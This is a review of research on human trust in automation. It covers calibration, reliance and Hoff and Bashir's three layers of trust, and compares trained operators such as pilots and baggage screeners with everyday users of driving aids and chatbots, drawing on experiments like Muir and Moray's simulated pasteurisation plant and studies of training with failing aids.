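# Trust in Automation: From Trained Operators to Everyday Users

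## Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers on trust in automation study how people come to depend on machines that take over part of a task, and how well that dependence fits what the machines can do. They began with pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators, but much of the automation they now study is on sale to anyone. An airline pilot and a new car owner may each switch on a system that steers for them. The pilot's airline selected them, taught them how the automation works and how attention drifts while it runs, and retests them at intervals. A second pilot sits alongside to monitor, and a regulator oversees the airline. The car owner has a manual and a licence certifying that they can drive. According to Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, driver education about these systems amounts to some extra pages in the manual, which owners seldom open.

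A trained operator, such as a pilot, uses automation as part of a job for which an employer has selected, trained and periodically tested them. An everyday user, such as the owner of a car with partial driving automation, uses an automated system without required training or supervision. Partial driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road.

### The basic terms

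Most of the field's vocabulary goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that combined the psychology of trust between people with experiments on trust in machines. The review defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", which covers an autopilot, a car that holds its lane and a chatbot that answers a medical question. Trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who has already done a sum by hand does not need to trust the calculator, because the answer is no longer uncertain.

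Reliance is the act of depending on the system, such as engaging the autopilot or acting on the chatbot's answer. Lee and See distinguished it from trust using a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was then the most widely used, had instead defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. Placing trust later in the sequence is a problem because workload and self-confidence also change what people do, and defining trust as behaviour would attribute their effects to trust.

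Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, find the 2004 definition too narrow in another respect, because people also trust a machine to complete a task when its failure would not make them directly vulnerable. Lucas and colleagues therefore define trust as confidence in an entity, especially in the consequences of its actions. The difference matters little for a car at motorway speed or a question about chest pain, because the user is directly vulnerable in both cases.

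Calibration is the fit between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. On a plot of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system or to a particular moment. A driver whose trust in a steering system is about right on average could still crash if they trust it as much in roadworks as on a clear, well-marked road.

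Calibrated trust may therefore be low. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, criticize some researchers for still aiming for maximum trust regardless of the technology. They also observe that driving studies more often judge whether a driver's trust suits the situation than measure its calibration. This is hard to avoid because questionnaire scores and failure rates have no common unit. Until someone sets a scale for comparing them, the diagonal remains a conceptual tool.

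For what goes wrong, the standard terms are those of Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished four relations between people and automation:

- Use is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by a human operator.
- Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.
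- Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.
- Abuse is the fault of designers and managers, who automate functions without due regard for human performance and leave the operator with whatever is left over.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one check in 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. In a million checks, it will catch 99 real faults and give about 10,000 false alarms. An operator who learns to ignore such a badly set alarm is responding sensibly, but will also miss real faults.

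### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust is one of several influences on reliance, so misuse does not prove overtrust and disuse does not prove distrust. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a bibliometric review, counts fourteen interrelated factors behind reliance, including trust, in Parasuraman and Riley's account, some of them drawn from data and some hypothetical.

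People sometimes rely on automation they do not trust. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) notes that an operator with a very high workload is likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it. An employer may also require staff to use a system they dislike. Conversely, a person may trust the automation but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

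Self-confidence also affects reliance. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. This confidence can be inaccurate. In one experiment, people rated their own ability above that of an automated system that researchers had based on those same people's behaviour and that performed exactly as well as they did. In another, participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but they were less likely to use the automated ones.

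Everyday users such as car owners can usually choose whether to use automation, so their reliance may follow their trust somewhat more closely than operators' does. Other factors still affect their choice. A tired driver with a long way to go, for example, has a reason to use the steering system that is unrelated to its merits. A log showing that the system was on for an hour is therefore evidence of reliance, but a questionnaire is needed to assess trust.

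### Three layers of trust

In 2015, after reviewing 127 studies, Hoff and Bashir sorted the sources of trust into three layers, which *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes as dispositional, situational and learned trust.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. Culture and personality influence it. In field studies of computerised manufacturing, the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff found that groups of operators with earlier exposure to computers trusted and accepted the new systems more. A comparison of online shoppers found that Finns were the most wary of a complex website design and Icelanders the most trusting. People who tend to trust automation can still monitor it well. In one condition of an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a measure of this tendency detected 53.4%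 of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for the other participants.

Situational trust varies with the circumstances and the person's state at the time. A driver may trust a steering system in daylight and doubt it in heavy rain. For operators, the usual example is workload. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes an overloaded operator who relies more on automation as showing situational trust, while the paper on space autonomy describes much the same operator as relying on automation without trusting it. The operator's behaviour fits both descriptions, so behaviour alone cannot show which is right.

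Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system. As *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024) explains for programmers' tools, it includes initial trust, formed before use from similar systems, brand reputation and technical knowledge, and dynamic trust, which changes during use. A pilot who moves to a new aircraft brings expectations from the last autopilot and the conversion course, then revises them in flight. Many early users of ChatGPT had much less to base their expectations on. Lucas and colleagues describe how these users immediately trusted its output, which later proved to contain invented references. They argue that people who have not yet seen a machine perform commonly assume it is perfect, perhaps because they are thinking of its benefits.

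The three layers are useful for sorting causes, but they are not a settled theory. Walker and colleagues object that the model does not clearly separate situational from learned trust, and that researchers use the two terms interchangeably. They prefer to divide the process into expectations, which form before use, and calibration, which covers everything a person learns from the system in different situations. *Trust in AI Revisited* argues more broadly that the frameworks writers on AI have adopted from automation research remain largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

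### What the word "expert" runs together

Hoff and Bashir's model places expertise in the subject under situational trust and experience of the system under learned trust. In everyday speech, "expert" covers both, and often also membership of an organisation that checks the person's work. The three need separate names because they serve different functions.

Task skill is the ability to do the task oneself, and therefore to notice when the system gets it wrong. System knowledge is an understanding of how a particular system works and where it fails, which lets a person anticipate where it is likely to go wrong. Supervision catches some of the errors that person misses and can change how they work. For example, when pilots favoured the automation over their own judgement, airlines had them practise turning it off.

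An experienced driver has task skill but may know nothing about the steering system. Casner and Hutchins cite a survey in which, for some functions, 20% of drivers did not know whether their car had them. A person who asks a chatbot about an illness may know neither enough medicine to spot a wrong answer nor when such systems invent things. The cases below are illustrations, and real people will fall between them.

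| Person and system | Task skill | System knowledge | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot with a familiar autopilot | High | High | Yes |
| Plant operator in the first week of the job | Low | Low | Yes |
| Experienced driver on the first day with partial driving automation | High | Low | No |
| Designer of a steering system who seldom drives, in their own car | Low | High | No |
| Doctor at home asking a chatbot about their own symptoms | High | Low | No |
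| Person without medical training asking a chatbot about an illness | Low | Low | No |

An airline pilot who drives home in a new car moves from the first row to the third. The pilot is the same person, but their knowledge is of a different system, and their employer has no say over how they drive.

Task skill affects trust by raising self-confidence, which inclines people to do the job themselves, and by making the automation's errors easier to notice. In a study of a navigation aid, system errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Lee and See attribute this to the greater self-confidence of drivers in the familiar city. It seems at least as likely that people who know the streets can recognise a bad route. If so, drivers in the unfamiliar city kept more of their trust partly because they missed errors.

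### How trust forms

Trust changes in a loop. A person starts with an expectation, uses the system to some degree, notices some of its errors, and revises their trust, which then affects how much they use it. The expectation rests on a mental model, the user's understanding of what the system does, when and why. Walker and colleagues propose a version of the loop for drivers in which personality, the media and other people shape the first model, and each drive gives the driver a chance to correct it.

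Walker and colleagues cite an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues of 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The drivers read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove a fixed route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured by questionnaire, rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road dropped out of their mental models. Trust could therefore be stable while a driver's understanding of the system was incomplete. Walker and colleagues conclude that the variety of situations a driver has met is a better measure of experience than the number of kilometres driven.

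The loop can also widen small differences in trust between people. Someone slightly wary of a system leaves it off, learns nothing about it and stays wary. Someone slightly more trusting switches it on, sees it work and trusts it more, then watches it less closely and may miss occasional faults. Lee and See suggest that this helps explain why people differ so widely in their trust, and why some settle into fully manual or fully automatic control. The effect should be strong for systems that carry out actions, such as steering, because people can observe them only while relying on them.

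Time-series analyses of operators' behaviour suggest that trust follows a first-order differential equation. In its simplest form such an equation reads

dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

where T is trust, P is the performance that the person perceives, on the same scale, and τ is a time constant. Trust moves fastest just after performance changes and closes about 63% of the gap in one time constant. Lee and See report that a time-series model of this kind accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The important symbol for everyday users is P. If they do not notice errors, P exceeds the system's real performance, and trust settles calmly at the wrong level. What would correct it is ground-truth feedback, meaning information from outside the system on whether its output was right. A driver gets some when the car crosses a lane marking. The person with the question about an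 illness may never get any.

Training and safeguards act on this loop from outside. Training can correct people's expectations before first use and show them failures they would otherwise rarely or never meet. Informal talk can also change expectations, for better or worse. In one study, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowing. Safeguards can change reliance directly. A car that switches off its steering assistance on roads it cannot handle prevents one kind of misuse, even if the driver's trust stays just as high.

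## How the research moved from trained operators to the public

Many of the field's basic findings about trust come from a simulated dairy. Researchers used it to study supervisory control, in which a person sets targets, watches a computer run the physical process, and takes over if something goes wrong. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces this arrangement to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. According to Lee and See, Sheridan had already argued that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. To test that idea, researchers needed a task in which people could choose between manual and automatic control and the automation could fail without hurting anyone.

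### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray's plant was a computer simulation. Jieun Lee later rebuilt it from their published account for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flowed from a main vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85°C went on to the output vat. Cooler milk returned to the main vat, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. Participants had to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry. They always set the heating by hand, but they could control the pump either by typing in each flow rate or by switching to an automatic controller. The researchers wanted to explain this choice.

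The researchers then made the pump unreliable. In the rebuilt version, it could follow its target exactly, run 10% too high, or vary at random around the target. Its display could also be accurate, read 10% too high, or vary at random, which gave nine versions of the plant. After every run, participants marked a 100 mm line to rate how much they trusted the pump, how predictable it was, and other qualities.

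Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), found that trust rested mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. Participants used automation they trusted and monitored it less, but took over manually when they distrusted it.

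John Lee, who later co-wrote the 2004 review, reported four more experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant in his 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. In the first, a fault's effect on trust lasted several trials. Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, as Jieun Lee summarises it, adds that trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and then partly recovered even while the fault continued. Participants may have learned to work around the fault.

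The later experiments added self-confidence, and people tended to run the plant by hand when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation. According to John Lee, the time-series model that accounted for most of the variance in reliance combined trust with self-confidence and each person's standing bias towards manual or automatic control, so trust alone would have explained less. In another pair of process-control experiments, *The dynamics of trust* found that trust was also linked to handing over a task when the partner was a person, though less strongly.

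### Students in the operator's seat

Muir and Moray call the people who ran their plant "operators", but according to Jieun Lee's comparison of the experiments, they were six male engineering students. They did receive training. In Lee's first replication, which followed the original procedure, participants practised manual control, then automatic control, then a free choice between the two. They needed 8 to 17 sessions before they could hold their score above 80%. But no employer had selected them or would test them again, and spoiled milk could cost them a bonus at most. They were neither trained operators nor everyday users as this report defines those terms.

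Other research on professional tasks also used students in place of trained operators, so much of what is known about operators' tasks comes from people who have never held the job. Pak, Rovira and colleagues point out in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* that studies meant to apply to soldiers often used college students because they were easy to recruit. Pearson and colleagues (2016) open with a mid-air collision in which a pilot ignored an automated instruction to climb and obeyed a controller who told him to descend, but they then surveyed 126 undergraduates online.

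Whether this matters depends on the finding. Lee's two replications, both with students in Japan, give some idea of which results are stable.

| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first replication | Lee, second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students | 12 engineering students, half of them women |
| Average performance score | 97.3 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Share of time in automatic mode | 12% | 64% | 27% |
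| Best predictor of overall trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |

The amount of reliance varied greatly. Lee suggests that people have grown used to automation since the 1980s, but also that low self-confidence may have led some participants to use the automatic controller. The plants also differed, as Lee did not know the original default pump rate, and Lee paid no bonus for good performance. The averages are misleading too. In the first replication, three people used only manual control and three others used only the automatic controller, so the 64% average describes few of the participants.

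The link between trust and use also looks less secure than is often assumed. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation. In Lee's first replication, the correlation between trust and time in automatic mode was 0.31, and in the second it was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. As expected, participants in the second replication used automatic mode more when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, but only slightly: 31% of the time, compared with 25% when their self-confidence exceeded their trust.

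The last row of the table concerns how trust develops. Muir had borrowed a theory of trust between people, in which a partner's consistent behaviour (predictability) matters first, then their reliable character (dependability), and finally confidence about situations that have not yet arisen (faith). In the pump experiment, faith mattered first. This result has remained influential, and it would fit the early ChatGPT users who trusted the system before they had any evidence about it. But Lee did not reproduce it. The ratings also correlated strongly with one another, and each analysis included about ten people or fewer, so none of these experiments provides strong evidence for ranking the three.

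Students in a simulator can show that trust falls when a pump misbehaves and grows again when it performs well, but they are a poor guide to how much a working operator would rely on the pump. Lee mentions a study by Balfe and colleagues in which predictability was an important part of trust for professional rail operators, and suggests that the laboratory participants differed because they knew nothing could go seriously wrong. Lee also presents the results as evidence about untrained "general users", so researchers have now used students at the same simulated plant to represent both operators and the public. Calling them untrained is odd, because participants in the first replication had at least eight training sessions.

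### The evidence of a shift

In *History and future of human-automation interaction*, Janssen, Donker and colleagues (2019) looked for changes over 50 years of a single journal, the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, including the years under its earlier name. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "automation", "automated" or "autonomous" and found 218 papers among 3,249, or about 7%. The number peaked at 82 in the 1980s and was down to 37 in the 2010s, so by this count automation did not become a more common subject.

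According to Janssen and colleagues, the kind of automation studied did change. Many early papers dealt with computerised psychological tests and with methods for extracting knowledge from experts. Factories, power plants and flight decks were prominent in the 1990s and early 2000s. More recent papers included online shopping, companion robots and partly automated cars, which led the team to conclude that research on non-professional users had increased. They treat the car as combining several trends, since it acts in the physical world, can kill, and is used by people who have not been trained to supervise it.

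This is reasonable evidence that the research moved toward the public, but it doesn't show much about how far. The review does not count the papers about non-professional users. Janssen and colleagues drew its themes from titles and abstracts, a method they call subjective, and they warn that their keyword search will have missed some relevant papers and included some irrelevant ones. A journal about people and computers may also have begun publishing work on consumer products sooner than an aviation journal did.

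The 127 studies behind Hoff and Bashir's three layers of trust give a different picture. They appeared between 2002 and 2013, and Pak and colleagues reproduce the counts by type of system:

| Type of system | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identification in combat | 31 | 24% |
| General help with decisions | 25 | 20% |
| Managing faults or monitoring tasks | 24 | 19% |
| Detecting weapons in luggage | 11 | 9% |
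| Identifying targets outside combat | 9 | 7% |
| Warning of collisions | 9 | 7% |
| Planning routes | 7 | 6% |
| Anything else | 11 | 9% |

Pak and colleagues say that the top four categories, which they class as military, security or industrial, make up nearly 80% of the studies. Those four add up to 91 studies, or 72%. The total reaches 79% with the fifth category, which they probably meant to include. The classification is also generous, because a general decision aid need not belong to any of those settings. Without decision aids, the other four categories still account for 75 studies, or 59%, so the broad claim that most of the studies come from those settings still holds.

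Early research focused on trained operators partly because automation arrived first in military, aviation and industrial work, and partly because of who funded the studies. Hancock and colleagues describe how the US Navy funded the research programme that first tested adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change, for use in cockpits.

Writers now apply the three-layer model to drivers and chatbot users. In 95 of the 127 studies behind the model, the automation selected or recommended a decision. It carried out an action, as a car does when it steers, in only five. Only eight studies examined the effects of age. The model may still suit the public, but few of these studies could have shown that it doesn't.

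Inagaki argued in 2006 that results from one kind of transport might not apply to another. As Pak and colleagues report the argument, drivers and pilots receive different amounts of training, and an emergency on the road usually leaves less time to react than one in the air. These differences should affect how much the automation does on its own and how much users trust it. Aircraft and cars may therefore need different automation, and researchers should study each kind of transport separately.

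The argument is persuasive about cars, where the user has little training and little time. A warning that works for a pilot with a minute to diagnose a fault may be useless to a driver with two seconds. It is harder to say which difference is responsible, because experiments on pilots and on drivers differ in training, time pressure and the consequences of error all at once. Research on chatbots can separate training from time pressure, because a person asking about an illness usually has no medical training but may have all evening to check the answer. If such people still accept wrong answers, lack of time cannot be the main explanation.

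Research on driving has adopted some ideas from the plant studies. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus and colleagues (2019) adopt Muir and Moray's view that a system's properties affect a person's trust in it, which in turn affects their decision to use it. Jieun Lee adapted the pump questionnaire for drivers in a simulator.

### How the measures changed

Muir and Moray asked about one pump, but a questionnaire published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000 was meant to work for any automated system. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Some are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", and others are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Using the same questionnaire makes it easier to compare groups or follow one group over time. The scores measure how much people trust a system, but not whether that trust is calibrated. The Complacency Potential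 Rating Scale asks about attitudes to familiar automation such as cash machines. It measures a general tendency, so a person could score high on it and still distrust their own car.

Researchers need separate measures for behaviour. In the dairy experiments, they recorded how long people used automatic mode and how many manual adjustments they made. John Lee also recorded how often people checked the automation, and found that they checked it more often when they did not trust it. With operators, researchers can also use physiological signals. Hancock and colleagues describe computer programs that estimate a person's workload from brain, heart and eye signals, often after training on data from that same person. This is practical in a cockpit simulator, but hardly so when someone is using a chatbot on a bus.

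Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance in a narrower sense, which means carrying on when it is silent. A single measure of reliance is too coarse for alarms because the two can vary separately. A nurse who has heard too many false alarms may ignore the next one but still assume that all is well while the monitor is quiet. A nurse who has found a patient in trouble beside a silent monitor has reason to check more often, but no new reason to ignore the alarm when it sounds.

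A similar split is needed for advice, because following a system is good only when it is right. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and two people each follow it 80 times.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Total followed | 80 | 80 |
| Rate of following when the system is right | 80% | 95% |
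| Rate of following when the system is wrong | 80% | 20% |

User A follows good and bad advice at the same rate, while User B can usually tell them apart. Their total reliance is the same, since both follow the system 80% of the time. This looks like perfect calibration because the system is 80% accurate.

The general relation is

F = p·r + (1 − p)·w

where F is the overall rate of following, p is the share of cases in which the system is right, r is the rate of following when it is right and w is the rate of following when it is wrong. Many combinations of r and w give the same F, so a study that reports only F cannot show whether reliance was appropriate.

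The difference can lead to many more wrong answers. If each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. User A then gets 68 answers right, 64 by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. User B gets 92 right. Someone who followed the system every time would get 80 right, which is more than User A, even though User A's caution seems well judged.

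User A lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The gap between r and w, which is 75 percentage points for User B and zero for User A, is only a rough counterpart, because it measures behaviour and resolution describes an attitude. User B might trust every answer equally but know enough about the subject to spot the bad ones.

User B might also have reached most of the same answers without looking at the system, in which case User B wasn't following it. Researchers can test for this by asking for an answer first, showing the system's advice, and then asking for a final answer. A change towards the advice is much better evidence of influence than agreement is. But people outside the laboratory seldom write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot, and doing so may make them think harder than they otherwise would.

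### What each research design can show

To study the public, researchers have also had to find alternatives to long sessions at a simulated control panel. They now use five study designs, each of which misses different things.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Long simulator sessions | How trust and reliance change as faults come and go | How people behave when an error could injure them or cost them their job |
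| Written scenarios | How the same people judge many systems when one feature changes at a time | Whether they would notice a failure or act on their judgement |
| Owner surveys | What people who live with a system believe about it and say they do | What they actually do while using it |
| Online experiments | How often many untrained people follow right and wrong advice | How their trust develops over months, or when the question is their own |
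| Conversation logs | What people ask a chatbot and how they respond to its answers | Whether they believed an answer, checked it elsewhere or acted on it |

Pak and colleagues compared consumer technologies using sixteen short written scenarios, which varied the field, the reliability of the automation, and whether it supplied information or made a decision. In one, a pacemaker adjusts itself to a woman's activity, and six months after surgery she is living normally. In another, a weather radio warns a rancher about a storm 500 miles away. Written scenarios let cadets, students and older adults judge the same events, which would be hard to arrange with real pacemakers.

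But people who read these stories also learn from them whether the automation worked. Real users often have to find that out themselves, and untrained users may never do so. Scenarios can therefore show how people react to an error they know about, while missing cases in which people keep trusting the automation too much because they never noticed the error.

In simulators and online experiments, participants have to notice errors themselves. Researchers know the right answers, so they can also measure r and w separately. Estimating w becomes difficult as systems improve. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a participant who sees 50 cases will meet one error on average, too few for a useful estimate. Researchers can add errors, but participants who see them often may become warier than they would be at home. A low rate of following wrong advice in such an experiment may therefore overstate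 how well people cope with a product that seldom fails.

Online recruitment has made large samples cheap and brought in participants from outside the university, but it does not by itself make the task realistic. A participant who is paid a small sum to read about an invented patient cannot look at the patient and risks nothing if the advice is bad. A survey of owners is better evidence of what people believe about a product they use. However, owners chose to buy the product, so the survey may miss the people who trusted it least.

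Records of real use avoid some of these problems, but they may not show why people acted as they did. Conversation logs capture questions that people cared enough to ask, but someone who stops typing may have been satisfied, unconvinced or interrupted. Crash records have the same limitation. Janssen and colleagues cite the first fatal crash of a partially automated Tesla Model S, whose driver had been visually distracted for a long time before the crash. They suggest that misplaced trust might have been a factor, but nobody knows why he was distracted.

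## What professional training does for trust, and where it fails

An employer can influence a trained operator's trust at many points. It chooses whom to hire, teaches them the system, has them practise handling its failures and retests them at intervals. It also provides written procedures, often a colleague to work beside, and a way to report problems. Some of these measures change what the operator believes about the automation, while others limit the harm if that belief is wrong. Trained people do not always rely on automation better than untrained people, so it matters which of these measures are effective.

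### What each measure adds

Selection mainly raises task skill. For example, the X-ray screeners who check cabin baggage at European airports have to meet a national authority's standards. An employer could also try to select people with a low general tendency to trust machines, but this might well backfire. In the experiment that Lee and See describe, the people who scored high on that tendency caught the most failures. Selection also complicates the research, because people who pass a selection test may have been better at the job before training. Comparing professionals with students therefore mixes the effects of selection, training, experience and often age.

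Training on a specific system gives operators their first mental model of it. A pilot who moves to a new aircraft learns which modes its autopilot has, what each one controls and when it disengages. From the start, the pilot can then trust the autopilot more for some functions and conditions than for others. But operators can forget limitations that they were taught and never encounter, as Beggiato and colleagues observed in drivers who had read about a system's limitations.

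Operators of a reliable system almost never see it fail on the job, so they may come to think it performs perfectly. Simulator training can remind them of the system's limitations. An instructor can make the autopilot fail, giving operators far more experience of failure than they would get on the job. This doesn't necessarily lower their overall trust much. Its main value is teaching them to recognize a failure and respond to it.

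Recurrent tests check that operators still have the skill. Under the standard US rules, an airline captain takes a proficiency check every year and either another check or a simulator session about six months later. A nuclear reactor operator takes an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

Researchers have measured the effect of repeated training most thoroughly in airport screening. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, report that European regulations require at least six hours of image training and testing in every six-month period. They cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners by Halbherr and colleagues, in which detection improved with the logarithm of training time and the gains were large up to about 50 hours. In its simplest form, such a curve reads

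performance = a + b ln(h)

where h is the number of hours and a and b are constants. Each doubling of training adds the same amount, so going from 25 to 50 hours helps as much as going from 50 to 100. At the legal minimum of twelve hours a year, recurrent training alone would take a little over four years to reach 50 hours.

Those hours teach screeners more about the task than about the automation. As Chavaillaz and colleagues note, screeners typically practise without any automatic aid, so they learn what a knife looks like from an odd angle but little about when a detection algorithm gets it wrong. Training does give them feedback that the job seldom provides, because the right answer to each training image is already known. A screener who misses a real knife at work will probably never find out.

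Written procedures act on reliance directly. For example, a rule may require pilots to check a fire warning against a second instrument before shutting down an engine, whether or not they trust the warning. Such a rule can prevent misuse without improving calibration, although the check also shows pilots how often the warning is right. Procedures are least useful in situations their writers did not foresee.

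A second crew member should catch errors that the first one misses, but fewer than if the two worked independently. If two people each missed 20% of automation failures independently, both would miss only 4%. A real crew would miss more than that, because its members look at the same displays, have had the same training, and may each assume that the other is checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 2001 that automation bias persisted in two-person aircrews. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise concludes that this bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

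Incident reporting lets operators learn from failures that happened to someone else. Suppose an autopilot fault appears once in 10,000 flights. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would encounter it about once in 20 years, but at an airline with 1,000 flights a day it would occur about every ten days. If crews report it, the airline can include it in the next simulator session. Reporting is most valuable for very reliable systems, because their failures are too rare for one person to learn from. Reporting works only if crews notice the fault and describe it fully.

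### Practising with automation that fails

Experimenters can test rehearsed failure more easily than the other measures, because they can decide who sees the automation fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey did this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each shown for ten seconds.

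People using an aid like this can make two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation. Mosier and Skitka called both automation bias.

The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded for not following instructions. On the first day, they practised finding and repairing faults by hand for four hours. On the second, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the rest. The experimenter gave feedback after each practice unit to make sure that the first group noticed the misses.

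In the test that followed, participants dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned that the aid could fail | Warned, and saw it miss two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
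| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone achieved little, since most of the people who had only the warning overlooked the first fault. After that, they did about as well as the others, having learned from one real failure roughly what the other group had learned in training. Training let people learn this before the first failure on the job, which matters a great deal if that failure could kill someone. Each group had about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference of 80% against 18% is unlikely to be chance.

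The training did not improve how participants handled wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, participants who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no more checking while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge the functions of an aid separately. Instructors therefore have to rehearse a failure of every important function, because a trainee who has seen a missed alarm may still accept a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues' conclusion conflicts with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread between functions of the same pump.

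Over the first nine faults, participants who later caught the wrong diagnosis looked at 89% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 49% among those who followed the wrong one. However, a fifth of those who followed it had just looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong, so telling them to check would not have helped. They may not have known how to interpret the readings, or may have discounted them because the aid disagreed.

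Two later Berlin studies compared the effect of a failure with that of good experience. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether that failure was their first or second. They found that failures had the stronger effect, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. This result is encouraging for trainers, who can include only a few failures in a course, but it does not show how long the effect lasts. In the experiment with missed alarms, the test came on the same day as the training, whereas a pilot may go months between simulator sessions.

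*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding from its review that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Seeing the aid fail during training made people much less likely to commit one kind of error the first time it was possible, but 18% of the trained group still overlooked the fault.

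### Whether experts rely better

Chavaillaz and colleagues compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had never screened baggage. Everyone looked at X-ray images of cabin bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group also had an automated aid. They could switch it off, set it to warn that the bag contained a weapon, or have it draw a red frame around the suspicious object. The aid was right 75% of the time. It never missed a weapon, but it sometimes gave a false alarm or framed the wrong object. The researchers told participants only that it might sometimes fail.

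They measured detection with d′, which rises when people spot more weapons and falls when they give more false alarms:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here H is the share of weapons a person spots, FA is the share of harmless bags they wrongly stop, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores zero.

Students scored 1.49 with the aid and 1.15 without it, while screeners scored 2.33 and 2.29. This suggests that only the students gained, although the difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The difference in gains was significant for locating the weapon, where the aid raised the students' success rate from 42% to 57% and the screeners' from 74% to 78%. On both measures, students with the aid still did much worse than screeners without it.

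The aid may also have helped the screeners in a way that d′ doesn't measure. In both groups, people with the aid were more willing to stop a bag. Converting the average scores back into percentages suggests that screeners with the aid caught about 84% of weapons instead of 76%, and wrongly stopped about 9% of harmless bags instead of 6%. An airport might gladly accept the extra false alarms in order to catch more weapons.

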